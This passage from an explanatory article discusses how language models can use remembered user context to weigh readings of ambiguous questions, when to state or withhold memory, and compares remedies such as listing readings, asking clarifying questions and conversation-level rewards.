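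Memory helps by changing the probabilities of the readings. Suppose again that 60% of people who ask whether chiropractors are doctors mean their training, 30% mean prescribing and 10% mean the title. The model remembers that this user recently asked about painkillers for a bad back. If that history is four times as common among people who mean prescribing as among the others, the probabilities become:

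- prescribing: 0.3 × 4 / (0.6 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1) = 63%
- training: 0.6 / 1.9 = 32%
- title: 0.1 / 1.9 = 5%

Under the earlier rule for dividing 200 words, the best answer now gives 150 words to prescribing and 50 to training, instead of the reverse. It still covers training because almost a third of users with this history would be asking about that. For example, someone with a bad back may be asking because a friend is thinking of becoming a chiropractor.

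Mowshowitz summarises the Spec as telling GPT to adjust to what it knows about the user, silently or naturally when possible, without overgeneralising or overriding the details of a request. This makes conversation smoother, but when the model does it silently, it chooses a reading without telling the user. If it guesses wrong, the user may not realise that the answer is about prescribing because of a conversation last month. The model can avoid this by stating its reading ("If you want to know whether they can prescribe...") without mentioning the user's back.

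Sometimes a model shouldn't reveal the memory at all. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example from the Spec in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT has information from another conversation that the user is pregnant, and has to keep that out of the message.

### What each remedy needs

These remedies depend on different information, and not all of them need a reply from the user.

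| Remedy | Knowledge of the readings | Estimates of their likelihood | Second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to list readings | The model has to find each reading and answer it | Not needed if every reading fits on the list | No |
| Prompting the model to ask when necessary | The model has to see what differs between readings, but can answer later | Needed to judge whether asking is worthwhile | Yes, when it asks |
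| Rewarding whole conversations | The simulated users have to hold the readings that real users have | The simulated users should hold them in realistic proportions | Only if the model asks |
| Using memory | The model has to recognise the readings that the memory bears on | Memory helps to estimate them | No |

A list is safest when a question has a few short, rival answers and the model knows them all. It works less well when the model lacks the facts. Saparina and Lapata's method scored an F1 of only 14 out of 100 on ambiguous AmbigQA questions when the model had to answer from its own knowledge. Asking the user which reading they mean can help there if the model knows the answer to that reading, and it avoids giving wrong answers to the other readings.

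Memory is most useful when it makes one reading much more likely than the rest. If someone who has spent the past hour planning a move to Boston asks how many universities are in Cambridge, the model can reasonably answer for Cambridge, Massachusetts, and say so. With a new user and no context, it can give the numbers for both the Massachusetts and English cities in one sentence.
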